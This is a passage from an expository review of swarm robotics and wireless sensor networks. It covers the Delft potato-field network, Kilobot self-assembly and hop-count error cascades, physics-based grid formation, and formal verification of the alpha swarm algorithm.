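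Langendoen and colleagues make a similar point about another clash, which they were able to fix. MintRoute has to receive its neighbours' traffic to judge each link's quality, while T-MAC turns the radio off during that traffic to save energy. Both protocols had worked in earlier experiments, but the descriptions of how to connect them left out these assumptions.

### Finding out what a network is doing

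Many of these faults lasted so long because the nodes sent very little information about their own state. At the trial in May, no data arrived at all because a student had put a half-finished version of T-MAC into the shared code the night before. The team took a long time to discover this because the nodes' status lights were off to save power, there was no equipment for recording radio traffic, and each node was supposed to send only one message every ten minutes. Deluge couldn't deliver a corrected program because it relied on the same broken radio software. The team could intervene only by opening the waterproof cases by hand, three hours' drive from Delft.

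The team had planned to make the nodes report their routing tables and counts of lost messages, but ran out of time. Most of what they learned came from indirect evidence. They inferred restarts from message numbers that jumped back to zero. Each data message also included the identity of the first neighbour that had handled it, so the team could later reconstruct most of the routes. Langendoen and colleagues recommend round-the-clock monitoring, with every software component able to report its current state and recent activity.

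Sending such reports would use the same radio and batteries as the measurements, and most of the reports would probably have been lost too. Keeping a log on each node would have avoided that problem. Each node had half a megabyte of storage, compared with the 16 bytes of data memory on the swimming microrobots. Deluge took half of that storage, and a 22-byte record every ten minutes would have filled the rest in about 80 days, so the log could have held everything the nodes measured before their batteries died. It wouldn't have helped the farmer that summer, but it would have preserved the data for the researchers.

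A much bigger network did better in the same year. *Trio*, by Dutta, Hui and colleagues, describes 557 solar-powered motes that covered about 50,000 square metres outdoors, with seven gateways, and ran continuously for the last four months of 2005. The technology of the time could therefore keep a large outdoor network running. The team included Jonathan Hui and David Culler, who designed Deluge, and Culler had also worked on Trickle. Their experience fits the Delft group's main lesson, that combining components takes detailed knowledge of each one. The evidence is only suggestive, because solar power removed the problem that stopped the potato network twice, and a network can run continuously without delivering most of its readings. Farm networks also remained difficult. *On the Experiences with Testbeds and Applications in Precision Farming*, by Hartung, Kulau and colleagues (2017), still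 lists scarce energy, poor connectivity and limited opportunities for maintenance among the problems to solve.

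## A thousand small robots that assemble a shape

The potato network's builders combined sensible rules and then discovered what the nodes did together. Teams at Harvard and the University of Wyoming instead started with the result they wanted, which was a crowd of robots forming a chosen shape at Harvard and an evenly spaced grid of sensors at Wyoming. Each team then worked out a local rule by hand, supported it with mathematics and tested it on real robots.

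### From a picture to a local rule

*Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014) describes how Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard got 1,024 robots to arrange themselves into shapes on a flat surface, with no leader or outside computer directing them. Few earlier swarms had more than 100 robots. The Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm* attributes this to the limits of coordination algorithms, and the Harvard team also mention the cost of the robots and the work of running them.

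The Kilobot is 33 millimetres wide. In *Kilobot*, Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues present it as a robot that one user can operate in large numbers, since charging or reprogramming a thousand takes no longer than ten. To keep it cheap, the designers used two vibration motors instead of wheels. These make the robot slide along, so it soon drifts off course. It sends messages by bouncing infrared light off the table to robots up to 10 centimetres away. The receiving robot can roughly estimate its distance from the sender by the brightness of the message, but it can't tell the direction.

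Every robot receives the same program, which includes a picture of the shape. The robots start in a tightly packed group, and a person places four specially programmed seed robots beside it to mark where the shape should go and which way it should face. The other robots then do the following:

1. Count hops. The seeds send the number 0. Every other robot takes the lowest number it receives from a neighbour, adds one and sends the result. The numbers, called a gradient, show how many steps each robot is from the seeds.
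2. Leave the group. A robot can tell from its neighbours' numbers whether it is on the outer edge. If it is, it may start moving, but only a random few go at a time, to avoid congestion.
3. Follow the edge. The robot travels around the stationary robots, using its distance to them to stay on course.
4. Find a position. Near the seeds, it calculates its coordinates from its distances to robots that already have theirs.
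5. Stop. Once inside the shape, the robot keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape again, or until it is next to a stationary robot with the same hop count. It then stays there for good.

The fourth step needs at least three stationary neighbours that are not in a straight line. Suppose they are at (0, 0), (36, 0) and (0, 48), in millimetres, and the new robot measures distances to them of 60, 48 and 36. The first two distances leave two possible positions, (36, 48) and (36, −48). Only the first is 36 millimetres from the third neighbour. If all three neighbours were in a line, both positions would fit all three distances. Once the new robot has stopped, later arrivals can use it as a reference point, so the coordinate system grows along with the shape.

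The stopping rule makes the shape grow in layers. When a robot reaches a stationary robot with the same hop count, it is at the end of a partly built row, so it stops there and extends the row by one robot.

### Twelve hours on the table

The full swarm formed two shapes in about 12 hours each. Robohub's *Thousand robot swarm self assembles into arbitrary shapes* lists a star, a wrench and the letter K, so a smaller group must have made one of the three. The team ran 11 trials with smaller groups, and in ten of them about 100 robots formed the same rectangle. Every trial produced a complete shape without anyone charging or reprogramming a robot.

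The shapes were good but not perfect. Small errors by individual robots left gaps and warped whole shapes. The team measured accuracy by comparing each robot's calculated position with its true position in an overhead camera image. The ten rectangles were about equally accurate, but the robots packed together differently each time. The algorithm allows this because it specifies only the outline, not a place for each robot.

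The warping is hard for the robots to detect because each one estimates its position from its neighbours' positions and so picks up their errors. Every robot in a bent letter K could report coordinates inside the intended shape, and only someone with a camera would see the bend.

The team proved that their algorithm will form any connected shape without holes, subject to a few restrictions that ensure robots can move along the edge, but the proof applies to an idealised swarm. The real swarm ran for tens of hours, long enough that rare faults occurred regularly.

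| What the method needs | What the hardware did | How the swarm coped |
|---|---|---|
| A clear path along the edge | Motors failed, and stalled robots blocked the way | The robot reset its motors, or signalled others to go around it |
| Stationary robots that stay where they are | Passing robots pushed them | The pushed robot recalculated its position |
| Accurate distances | Readings were noisy and varied from robot to robot | Neighbours compared readings |
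| Steady movement along the edge | Slow robots caused traffic jams | The shape still formed, with delays |

A Kilobot has no sensor that directly detects when it has stalled or been pushed by another robot, but it can infer both faults from its distances to its neighbours. It is probably stuck if its motors are running and those distances don't change, and something has moved it if they change while it is supposed to be stationary. The team considered this use of neighbours to detect faults essential for running such a large swarm without human help.

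Some group behaviour emerged that was in neither the program nor the mathematical models. Robots following the edge sometimes bumped stationary ones and pushed them into sharp corners. More robots then hit the corners and made them sharper, so the starting group developed a ragged edge as it shrank. The robots still formed the shape.

### One low number among a thousand robots

Hop counts can keep changing in a large swarm, although in theory they always settle and correct themselves if a robot moves or fails. Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues tested the basic version of hop counting on its own in *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior* (2017), using 10 to 1,001 stationary Kilobots and one seed. With 10 robots, the counts were stable. With 100, errors occasionally spread outwards and then disappeared. With 256 and 504, the waves of errors began to overlap, and with 1,001 the counts never settled.

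An error that is too low spreads because each robot takes the lowest number it receives and adds one. Suppose a robot is ten hops from the seed and two of its neighbours are nine hops away. If one of them wrongly sends 12, the robot still receives a 9 from the other and correctly sends 10. But if one of them wrongly sends 3, the robot sends 4, the next one out sends 5, and the error travels to the edge of the swarm. Trickle has a similar weakness, because a faulty program with the highest version number replaces every good one.

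Lost messages can't start this kind of error, because a missing message can only make a number too high. False low numbers have rarer causes, such as a corrupted message that passes the error check, a software bug, or a distance reading that makes a robot further away look like an immediate neighbour. Earlier models allowed for lost messages and failed robots but not for these rarer causes.

The errors also last longer as they travel. Each robot collects messages for two seconds before updating its number, and the robots' two-second periods don't line up. A wrong number that a robot sends during one period can therefore spoil two of its neighbour's periods, three of the next robot's, and so on.

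Gauci and colleagues worked out how much this matters for robots in a single line. If each robot makes a spontaneous error in one out of every $K$ periods, a robot $g$ hops from the seed has a wrong number for this fraction of the time:

$$1-\prod_{j=2}^{g}\left(1-\frac{\alpha j}{K}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on how messages are spread over a period, and is about 0.76 for Kilobots. To test the formula, they lined up 104 robots and made them send false low numbers at four different rates. The formula fitted the results well.

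They conclude that making individual robots more reliable is not a viable solution. They calculate that in a swarm of 1,000, reducing each robot's error rate from one in 100 periods to one in 1,000 only increases the average time between errors from 2 seconds to 3.16. But this calculation counts a period with ten errors the same as a period with one, so it misses most of the improvement. Under the formula for a line, the same change would reduce how often a robot 40 hops out is wrong from 99.9% of the time to about 47%, and another tenfold improvement would reduce it to about 6%. The benefit would be smaller in a two-dimensional swarm, where errors from many more robots can reach each one. Improving reliability still seems worthwhile, even if it wouldn't be enough alone.

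The other remedy they suggest is to make a robot wait for several confirmations before accepting a lower number. This stops isolated errors but also slows the response to real changes. The 2014 swarm formed its shapes despite relying on hop counts, probably because it had extra fault checks that the basic version lacks.

### Carving instead of building

The letter K took twelve hours to form because only robots on the outer edge can move, they have to move precisely, and each one can get stuck behind a slower one. Gauci, Nagpal and Rubenstein, in *Programmable Self-Disassembly for Shape Formation in Large-Scale Robot Collectives*, avoid most of these problems by starting with a solid block of 725 Kilobots and removing the ones they don't need. The robots calculate their positions without moving, then those outside the desired shape leave by moving towards or away from a lamp. In one trial,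 every robot had calculated its position after 40 minutes, and a starfish shape was complete after 90.

That is about eight times as fast as the 12-hour trials, although with fewer robots. Many robots can leave at once, and it doesn't matter exactly where they go. But the finished shape contains only some of the robots, and some shapes have pockets that a robot can't leave by heading straight towards or away from the lamp.

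The robots use the lowest-number rule to agree on when to start leaving. A robot that has no position yet sends 0, and the others send one more than the lowest number they receive. The numbers can pass a set threshold only after the last 0 disappears, so one robot that never finds its position can hold up the whole swarm. This rarely happened, and Gauci and colleagues suggest that a later version could go ahead once a large majority of the robots are ready.

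More recent work has tried joining Kilobots together, which the Harvard team had named as a next step after seeing how army ants link up. Rubenstein told National Geographic, in *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, that physical connection is always difficult because a docking mechanism affects the design of the whole robot. Obilikpa, Talamali and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Plug-and-Play Robotic Fabrics Based on Kilobot Modules*, connect Kilobots with springs or rods to make a flexible sheet. Their supplementary videos show sheets from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 modules moving in a straight line, and smaller sheets handling objects. The largest sheet has 81 modules, less than a tenth of the 2014 swarm. This doesn't mean that swarms have stopped growing, because getting modules that pull on each other to move as one is a different problem from forming a shape out of loose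 robots.

### A sensing grid made of pushes and pulls

Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, started from a different goal for the group. They wanted very small aircraft, released from a canister in mid-air, to spread out into a hexagonal grid. The aircraft could then act as a distributed sensor, such as one large virtual antenna that sharpens radar images.

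The Wyoming team used school geometry to let nodes find their places in a hexagon without measuring angles or counting neighbours. If six circles of radius $R$ are centred on the edge of another circle of radius $R$, their intersections mark out a hexagon. Nodes that stay a distance $R$ from their nearest neighbours will therefore tend to form a hexagonal grid, so the local rule only has to maintain that distance.

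Each node calculates an imaginary force from every neighbour it can sense and moves as if the force were real. When all the nodes have a mass of 1, the size of the force is

$$F=\min\left(F_{\max},\ \frac{G}{r^{p}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the distance to the neighbour, $G$ sets the strength of the force, $p$ sets how fast it weakens with distance, and $F_{\max}$ is a cap. The force pushes the nodes apart if $r$ is less than $R$ and pulls them together if $r$ is between $R$ and $1.5R$. Beyond $1.5R$ there is no force. In a perfect grid, the second-nearest neighbours are about $1.73R$ away, so this limit leaves them out.

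The team's usual settings were $R = 50$, $G = 1{,}200$, $p = 2$ and $F_{\max} = 1$. Suppose node A is at (0, 0), B is at (40, 0) and C is at (0, 60), all at rest. B is too close to A, so it pushes A left with a force of 1,200 ÷ 40² = 0.75. C is too far away, so it pulls A up with a force of 1,200 ÷ 60² = 0.33. With a time step of 1 and no friction, A moves to (−0.75, 0.33). B and C do the same calculation at the same time.

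| Pair | Distance before | Force | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40.0 | 0.75, push | 41.4 |
| A and C | 60.0 | 0.33, pull | 59.1 |
| B and C | 72.1 | 0.23, pull | 71.8 |

All three distances have moved towards 50. Repeating the step would bring the nodes towards an equilateral triangle, with friction to stop them from overshooting forever. No node needs coordinates, a picture or messages, but each must sense the direction of its neighbours, which a Kilobot can't do.

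In simulations of 200 nodes, the rule produced a recognisable hexagonal grid within 1,000 steps. On average, its lines were 5.6 degrees out of alignment, compared with 15 degrees for a random arrangement. The grid in the team's example had a flaw near the centre and an irregular outer edge, since the rule does not specify the overall outline. After the team removed 50 of 99 nodes at random, the grid was smaller but still intact.

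Square grids show the limits of a local rule more clearly. The team labelled half of the nodes "up" and half "down", and gave pairs with the same label a longer target distance than pairs with different labels. Small squares formed everywhere, but they didn't line up across the swarm, and the average error was 12.8 degrees. When nodes in crowded spots were allowed to switch labels occasionally, the surplus nodes moved to other parts of the grid and the error fell to 4.9 degrees.

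### The threshold that the theory predicts

With $G$ at 1,200, several simulated nodes often settle at the same grid point. The extra nodes serve as spares if others fail, but the grid covers less area. The Wyoming team wanted to know how weak the force must be for these clusters to separate.

They considered two nodes sharing the centre of a hexagon, with one node at each of its six corners. The two central nodes are almost touching, so each pushes the other away with the maximum force, $F_{\max}$. If one of them starts to slip out between two corner nodes, four of the six corners push or pull it back. Each exerts a force of $G/R^p$ at an angle of 30 degrees to the escape path, so it contributes $\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}$ of that force along the path. Together they contribute $2\sqrt{3}\,G/R^p$. The cluster separates when the outward force is greater, which happens when $G$ falls below

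$$G_t=\frac{F_{\max}R^{p}}{2\sqrt{3}}$$

For the usual settings, this gives a threshold of 722. In simulations, the clusters separated at 687 on average. Across 18 combinations of settings, with predicted thresholds from 36 to 289,000, every prediction was within 6% of the observed value. The number of nodes doesn't appear in the formula because each node interacts only with those nearby.

Spears and colleagues could use their formula for design, whereas nobody had such a formula for the flock. They recommend a $G$ of about $0.9G_t$ for a grid with single nodes and $1.8G_t$ for a good grid with clusters. Much higher values shrink the grid. In one comparison, 200 nodes formed 29 clusters at a $G$ of 1,200, 16 at 2,400 and 7 at 4,800.

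The evidence for the threshold comes entirely from simulation, though, and the simulated nodes are points that can overlap, while real aircraft would collide. The team left collision avoidance to separate software, but that software would add forces that are not in the formula.

They tested the basic rule on seven wheeled robots, with a target distance of 23 inches. In all ten trials, the robots formed a hexagon with one robot in the middle, with final distances of 20.5 to 26 inches. They also moved about a foot towards a window while holding the formation. The trials couldn't test the threshold because seven robots are exactly enough for one hexagon, which left no spare robot to form a cluster with.

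### Guarantees and mid-course changes

The Harvard proof guarantees the final shape if the robots behave as the model assumes. The Wyoming formula predicts only whether nodes will cluster and doesn't rule out flaws in the grid.

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots*, aim for a proof about the final pattern with robots that have no seed robots to start from, send no messages and carry no picture of the shape. They list the arrangements of neighbours that the robots would see around them in the wanted pattern. A robot stays still if its surroundings match one of these arrangements and moves otherwise. The designer then has to check whether the same arrangements also fit together into an unwanted pattern. If they do, the robots could settle there and need better sensors. A robot that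 can sense neighbours in eight positions can be in only 255 different situations, however large the swarm is. Most of the proof can therefore avoid the state explosion that makes model checking hard for large swarms.

The proof covers collisions and break-ups of the group as well as the formation of the pattern. It assumes that the robots start as one connected group and that each can sense its neighbours well enough to tell whether they are moving. In the version that Coppola and colleagues analyse, the robots also share a common direction, such as north. The proof shows that a sequence of moves leading to the pattern always exists, but not that the swarm will form the pattern by a certain time. They tested the method only in simulation. The sensing assumption is the most likely to fail on real hardware, since the Kilobots' distance readings stayed noisy and uneven even after calibration.

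A Kilobot supervisor chooses the picture and the position of the seeds before the robots start moving, and has few options after that. According to National Geographic, ants that reach water form a bridge unprompted, but Kilobots would need a picture of the bridge. A robot that has stopped stays in place for the rest of the run, so a supervisor who wants a different result halfway through must reprogram the swarm and start again.

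Even watching the robots can give misleading results. In the hop-count experiment, each robot showed its number as a coloured light, but the camera software could reliably distinguish only six colours, so the colours repeated every six hops. A robot whose number was off by exactly six looked correct. Gauci and colleagues think this is why the error rate seemed to fall among the robots furthest from the seed.

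With the Wyoming method, a supervisor can adjust $G$ during a mission. Below the threshold, the formation flows around obstacles like a liquid, and above it, the formation is more rigid. Spears and colleagues suggest lowering $G$ to get past an obstacle and raising it again afterwards. But when they slowly reduced $G$ from 1,200 in a simulation, the clusters hardly changed until it reached about 700, and they had completely separated by 600. A supervisor without the formula might think the control wasn't working and reduce $G$ too far.

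The new value also has to reach every node. The rule needs no messages, so the designers would have to add a radio link to send the value. Any node that missed the update would keep using the old value, and the supervisor wouldn't know unless the nodes could also reply.

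## Proving that a wireless swarm stays together

The robots in the Wyoming grid have to sense how far away their neighbours are and in which direction. The alpha algorithm, which Julien Nembrini, Alan Winfield and colleagues developed in Bristol, needs much less information. A robot counts the neighbours that answer its radio calls and turns back if there are too few. Because the rule is simple, computer scientists have used it as a test case for proving that a swarm stays together. In a simplified model, they showed that it keeps two robots together but fails for three.

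### Turning back when contact is lost

Nembrini and Winfield, in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, begin with two robots. Each transmits at regular intervals and listens for the other. A reply shows that the other robot is in range, but not where it is. If the two drift out of range, both turn round and drive back towards each other. Once back in contact, each picks a new random heading, so the pair wanders but stays together.

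In a larger group, turning back after every lost contact makes the robots clump together, because each one tries to stay in range of all the others. The alpha algorithm therefore sets a threshold, $\alpha$, for the number of neighbours a robot needs:

1. Drive forward, steering around anything in the way.
2. At regular intervals, send a call and count the neighbours that answer.
3. If the count falls below $\alpha$, turn through 180 degrees and drive on.
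4. When the count recovers, turn to a random heading. This stops the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

Winfield, Sa and colleagues write in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* that a higher threshold gives a smaller, better connected swarm.

Nembrini and Winfield tested the algorithm in simulation. They counted a run as a failure if the radio network stayed broken for longer than ten calling intervals. The swarm stayed together in 85% of runs with 20 robots, but only 66% of runs with 60.

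### Writing "stays connected" in temporal logic

A simulation covers only some of the possible runs. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of a model, but someone must first write "the swarm stays connected" in a form that the program can test. Winfield and colleagues proposed writing it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

| Operator | Name | Meaning when placed before "robot 1 is connected" |
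|---|---|---|
| $\bigcirc$ | Next | Robot 1 is connected at the next step |
| $\Box$ | Always | Robot 1 is connected now and at every later step |
| $\Diamond$ | Sometime | Robot 1 is connected now or at some later step |

Let $\mathrm{con}_i$ mean that robot $i$ has at least $\alpha$ neighbours in range. The formula $\Box\,\mathrm{con}_i$ is too strict, because under the alpha algorithm a robot turns back only after it has lost contact. The formula $\Diamond\,\mathrm{con}_i$ is too weak, because a robot that starts in contact and then drives away forever would satisfy it. Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) published early results on checking the algorithm, and Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, extended them with a formula that combines the two operators:

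$$\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{con}_i$$

The formula $\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{con}_i$ means that at every step, robot $i$ is either connected or will be connected later. The robot can lose contact any number of times, as long as it always reconnects. The swarm passes if this is true of every robot. Swapping the operators gives $\Diamond\Box\,\mathrm{con}_i$, which means that from some step on, the robot stays connected.

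The formula sets no deadline for regaining contact, whereas Nembrini and Winfield allowed only ten calling intervals. The formula also checks each robot separately. If the threshold is 1, four robots could split into two separate pairs and all four would still count as connected. Dixon and colleagues point this out, and it doesn't affect their results because they used only two or three robots. But anyone who used the formula for 20 robots could approve a swarm that had split into ten pairs.

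Temporal logic was one of several options. NASA had a concept called the Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, or ANTS, in which small spacecraft would study the asteroid belt. Christopher Rouff and colleagues compared formal methods for it and selected four:

- Communicating Sequential Processes describes programs by the events and messages they share.
- The Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems adds priorities and probabilities to actions.
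- X-machines are state machines with a memory.
- Unity Logic supports proofs about how a program's state changes.

Rouff's team concluded in 2004 that no single method had every property needed to assure the behaviour of a spacecraft swarm, according to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022). Dixon and colleagues say the team called for new techniques but did not carry out a full verification. Researchers still choose a notation to suit the problem. For example, the 2025 work on shape formation uses Z, while the 2026 technical report on compositional design starts from a written protocol for the group.

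### Two robots pass and three fail

Dixon and colleagues placed two or three robots on a square grid measuring between 5 by 5 and 8 by 8. The edges wrap around, so a robot that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, and at first it can detect others only in the eight squares around it. It is either in forward mode, its normal state, or in coherence mode, in which it is trying to get back to the swarm. With a threshold of 1, it behaves as follows:

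| Mode | Neighbour in range? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Move forward |
| Forward | No | Turn round and switch to coherence mode |
| Coherence | No | Move forward |
| Coherence | Yes | Turn left or right and switch to forward mode |

A robot sidesteps if another one is in the square ahead. The team checked this model with NuSMV, a model checker that prints a sequence of moves, called a counterexample, if it finds a violation.

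With two robots, the result depended on the timing of their moves. The property failed when one robot could take many steps before the other moved, when the robots took turns in a varying order, and when they took turns in a fixed order. In one counterexample, a robot drove out of range and then had to wait while the other moved twice. By the time it turned back, the other had gone too far, and they ended up driving north and west forever. When both robots moved at the same time, the property held on every grid the team tried.

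Dixon and colleagues decided that simultaneous movement was more realistic than the option with the loosest timing. Real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per movement step, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same time. Dixon's team had expected the loosest timing to be the most realistic because real robots have no shared clock.

That argument is reasonable, but it makes the two-robot proof depend on both robots noticing the break. Nembrini and Winfield warn that if only one reacts, it could chase the other forever at the same speed. On the real robots, the sensors that stood in for short-range radio reached further in some directions than in others, so one robot could detect another that couldn't detect it. The proof doesn't cover that case because contact in the model is always mutual.

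Three robots failed on every grid, even when they all moved at once. In the counterexample for the 5 by 5 grid, robots 1 and 2 are in one column and robot 3 is in the next.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Row 0, north | Row 1, north | Row 0, south |
| 1 | Row 1, north | Row 2, north | Row −1, south, out of contact |
| 2 | Row 2, north | Row 3, north | Row 0, north, out of contact |
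| 3 | Row 3, north | Row 4, north | Row 1, north, out of contact |

On this grid, row −1 is the same as row 4. Robot 3 turns back correctly, but by then it is two rows behind robot 1 and moving no faster. Robots 1 and 2 are still connected to each other, which meets the threshold, so neither turns back.

Neither doubling the detection range nor raising the threshold to 2 helped. With the higher threshold, all three robots could end up heading north in coherence mode, each looking for a swarm that no longer existed. The team reproduced the three-robot failures in a separate simulation. They also proved that, when all robots move at once, a failure that doesn't depend on the wrap-around edges will occur on every larger grid too, though a pass on a small grid doesn't guarantee a pass on larger ones.

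### A repair, and what the grid leaves out

Nembrini already knew about the underlying flaw. If a single radio link connects two parts of a swarm and breaks, the robots at either end may still have enough neighbours that neither turns back. Larger swarms have more chances to form such a link, which fits the fall in successful runs from 85% to 66%.

In his beta algorithm, robots share their lists of neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If that number is at or below a threshold, $\beta$, the robot turns back. Suppose A loses B, while C and D still have B in range. A carries on if $\beta$ is 1 and turns back if $\beta$ is 2. In simulations, a $\beta$ of 2 was enough to keep the swarm together.

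An operator can also use the threshold $\beta$ to control how widely the swarm spreads. When Nembrini and Winfield raised $\beta$ from 1 to 20 in a simulated swarm of 40, the swarm took about 100,000 time steps to contract. When they lowered it again, the swarm spread out in about a quarter of that time. An operator who lets the swarm spread too far will therefore probably wait a long time for it to contract.

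Seven real robots running the beta algorithm typically split up after about two minutes, or 35 messages, compared with 1,000 messages in a successful simulated run. Nembrini and Winfield mainly blame the infrared sensors that the robots used to avoid collisions. The sensors interfered with each other, so robots swerved away from obstacles that weren't there.

In the grid model, a robot sidesteps only when the next square really is occupied, so model checking could not have found this fault. When an algorithm passes, Dixon and colleagues recommend making the model more realistic and checking again. After a failure, a person has to study the counterexample and decide whether to change the algorithm or the model.

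Checking one robot more carefully wouldn't solve the problem either. RoboStar, a research group at York, has modelled a single robot running the alpha algorithm and checked its behaviour, including its timing. This helps find programming errors, but all three robots in the counterexample followed the rule correctly.

Schupp and colleagues argue that models should include continuous motion, since it can affect what emerges. They use hybrid automata, which combine a robot's modes with equations for quantities that change smoothly. Their test case is a group of robots that gradually come to flash in unison, although no robot has an instruction to synchronise the group. Each robot has a clock, and when the clock reaches a limit, the robot flashes and resets it to zero. Every other robot then multiplies its clock reading by a fixed factor greater than 1, or resets its clock to zero if the result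 would reach the limit.

The extra realism makes checking harder. No program can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it will reach a given state, so the tools calculate a region that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the region includes a forbidden state, the swarm may still be unable to reach it. The combined model also grows exponentially with the number of robots.

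### From 512 states to 2^90

Even on the simple grid, the number of states soon becomes too large to search. On an 8 by 8 grid, a robot can be in any of 64 squares, with four headings and two modes. That makes 64 × 4 × 2 = 512 states, or $2^9$, and each extra robot multiplies the total by 512.

| Robots | Joint states |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2^9$ = 512 |
| 2 | $2^{18}$ = 262,144 |
| 3 | $2^{27}$ = 134,217,728 |
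| 10 | $2^{90}$ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

These totals are slightly too high, because two robots can't share a square. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 39 billion years to examine all the states for ten robots. Most of Dixon and colleagues' two-robot checks took less than two minutes, while some of their three-robot checks took several hours.

Model checkers can store a large set of states in a compact form, so they don't always have to examine states one by one. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked a swarm of five robots with 2.76 × 10³⁴ joint states in just over three minutes. Their model tracks more details than the one above. With seven robots, the program ran out of time.

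Symmetry also reduces the number of states to check. Moving a whole swarm three squares east doesn't change which robots are in range of each other, so Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) describe the swarm relative to a reference instead of by absolute positions. On the 8 by 8 grid, leaving out one robot's absolute position would divide the number of states by 64. For ten robots, that reduces $2^{90}$ to $2^{84}$, which is still far too many to examine individually.

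### Counting robots instead of tracking each one

A bigger saving comes from recording how many robots are in each state and ignoring which robots they are. This is called counting abstraction. Suppose five robots are collecting food, and each is in one of six states, such as resting or searching. If the model tracks each robot separately, there are $6^5$ = 7,776 joint states. If it only counts them, the number of possibilities is

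$$\binom{5+6-1}{5}=\binom{10}{5}=252$$

The reduction grows with the size of the swarm. Fifty robots would have about 8 × 10³⁸ joint states but fewer than 3.5 million counts. Dixon and colleagues describe a study that used this method with a probabilistic model checker to examine properties such as the energy of a food-collecting swarm.

However, the model has to leave out most of the detail about each robot. It can no longer track a particular robot, and it can have only a few states. Merely counting how many robots are in each state barely helps with the alpha algorithm, where positions are essential, because ten robots with 512 states each would still have about 3.7 × 10²⁰ possible combinations of counts.

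Modellers can replace positions with probabilities, such as the chance that a robot loses contact during the next step. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, lists a model of an alpha swarm with estimated probabilities that its makers tested against simulations. Coppola and colleagues caution that such an analysis relies on statistical assumptions that don't always hold.

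### One answer for every swarm size

Swarms gain and lose robots, so a designer may want a result that holds for any number. This is called parameterised verification. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do it by modelling one or a few robots individually and combining all the others into a single abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states are occupied, but not by how many robots. The method then works as follows:

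1. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for every larger swarm.
2. If it fails, look for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots no longer changes any result. This is necessary because the abstract model can also do things that no real swarm could, so the failure may be a false alarm.
3. If there is a cutoff, check each size up to it.

They applied this to the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid. The abstract model failed, and the program then took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three robots. Checking a swarm of three took another 15 seconds, and it also failed. In this model, the alpha algorithm therefore fails for every swarm of three or more robots.

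The paper gives the threshold as 2, but the results it reports fit a threshold of 1. In those results two robots passed, which would be impossible if each needed two neighbours. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion for larger swarms, because that conclusion is easy to confirm by hand. The robots in this model start in the same square and can share squares. Suppose 99 of 100 robots head east and one heads west. The 99 stay in contact with each other and carry on, while the last robot turns round and follows two squares behind them forever.

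The result proves that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. If 20 robots choose among four headings at random, the chance that 19 go one way and one goes the opposite way is about one in 14 billion. The swarms in the 15% of simulated runs that failed must have split up in other ways. A supervisor deciding whether to launch would need the simulated failure rate as well as the proof.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite a 1986 result by Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen that the general problem is undecidable, which means no procedure can correctly determine, for every system and every property, whether the property holds at all sizes. Some swarms have no cutoff, so the search for one may never end.

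The problem becomes decidable for a restricted type of swarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, require the following:

- The robots are identical, and each has a finite number of states.
- They move on a finite grid with wrap-around edges.
- They all act at once.
- Each reacts to which actions its neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them.

They also ask whether there is a swarm size above which the property always holds. Their example is ten flying robots that stay in formation until somebody adds an eleventh. For swarms that meet the conditions, their procedure is guaranteed to find such a threshold if there is one.

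The finite grid is the most awkward condition, because a real swarm normally spreads over more ground as it grows. A result for every swarm size on a 5 by 5 grid also covers a million robots on 25 squares, which is possible only because robots in the model can share squares. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their first method cannot handle collision avoidance.

### Proofs for particular swarms

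Because the problem is undecidable, no program can settle every case, but people can still prove that a particular algorithm works. Coppola and colleagues, for example, do this by reasoning from local arrangements of neighbours. They describe 1,000 robots that are supposed to form a line. A robot with neighbours on every side can detect that the line isn't finished, even though it can't see most of the swarm.

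Coppola and colleagues' method prevents the group from separating, while robots using the alpha algorithm can lose contact and then try to regain it. But Coppola's method requires each robot to know where its neighbours are, which robots in an alpha swarm don't. Each robot must also wait for its neighbours to stop before it moves. The only assumption the proof can't drop is that the group starts out connected, because two groups that start out of range of each other in open space might never meet.

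Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, prove that a chain of flying robots will keep a rescue team in contact with its base. One drone accompanies the team, and others relay radio signals between it and the base. The proof covers any number of robots and allows them to be anywhere on a flat plane, rather than only on a grid. It shows that at every step an unbroken chain connects the base to the team's drone, and no two robots are in the same place. This guarantee is stronger than $\Box\Diamond\,\mathrm{con}_i$, which allows breaks of any length.

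A person with expertise has to construct the proof, but a program called Coq checks every step. Balabonski and colleagues designed the robots' rules and the proof together, adjusting the conditions on both until the proof worked. By contrast, Winfield and the computer scientists he worked with tried to verify the alpha algorithm after it had been designed.

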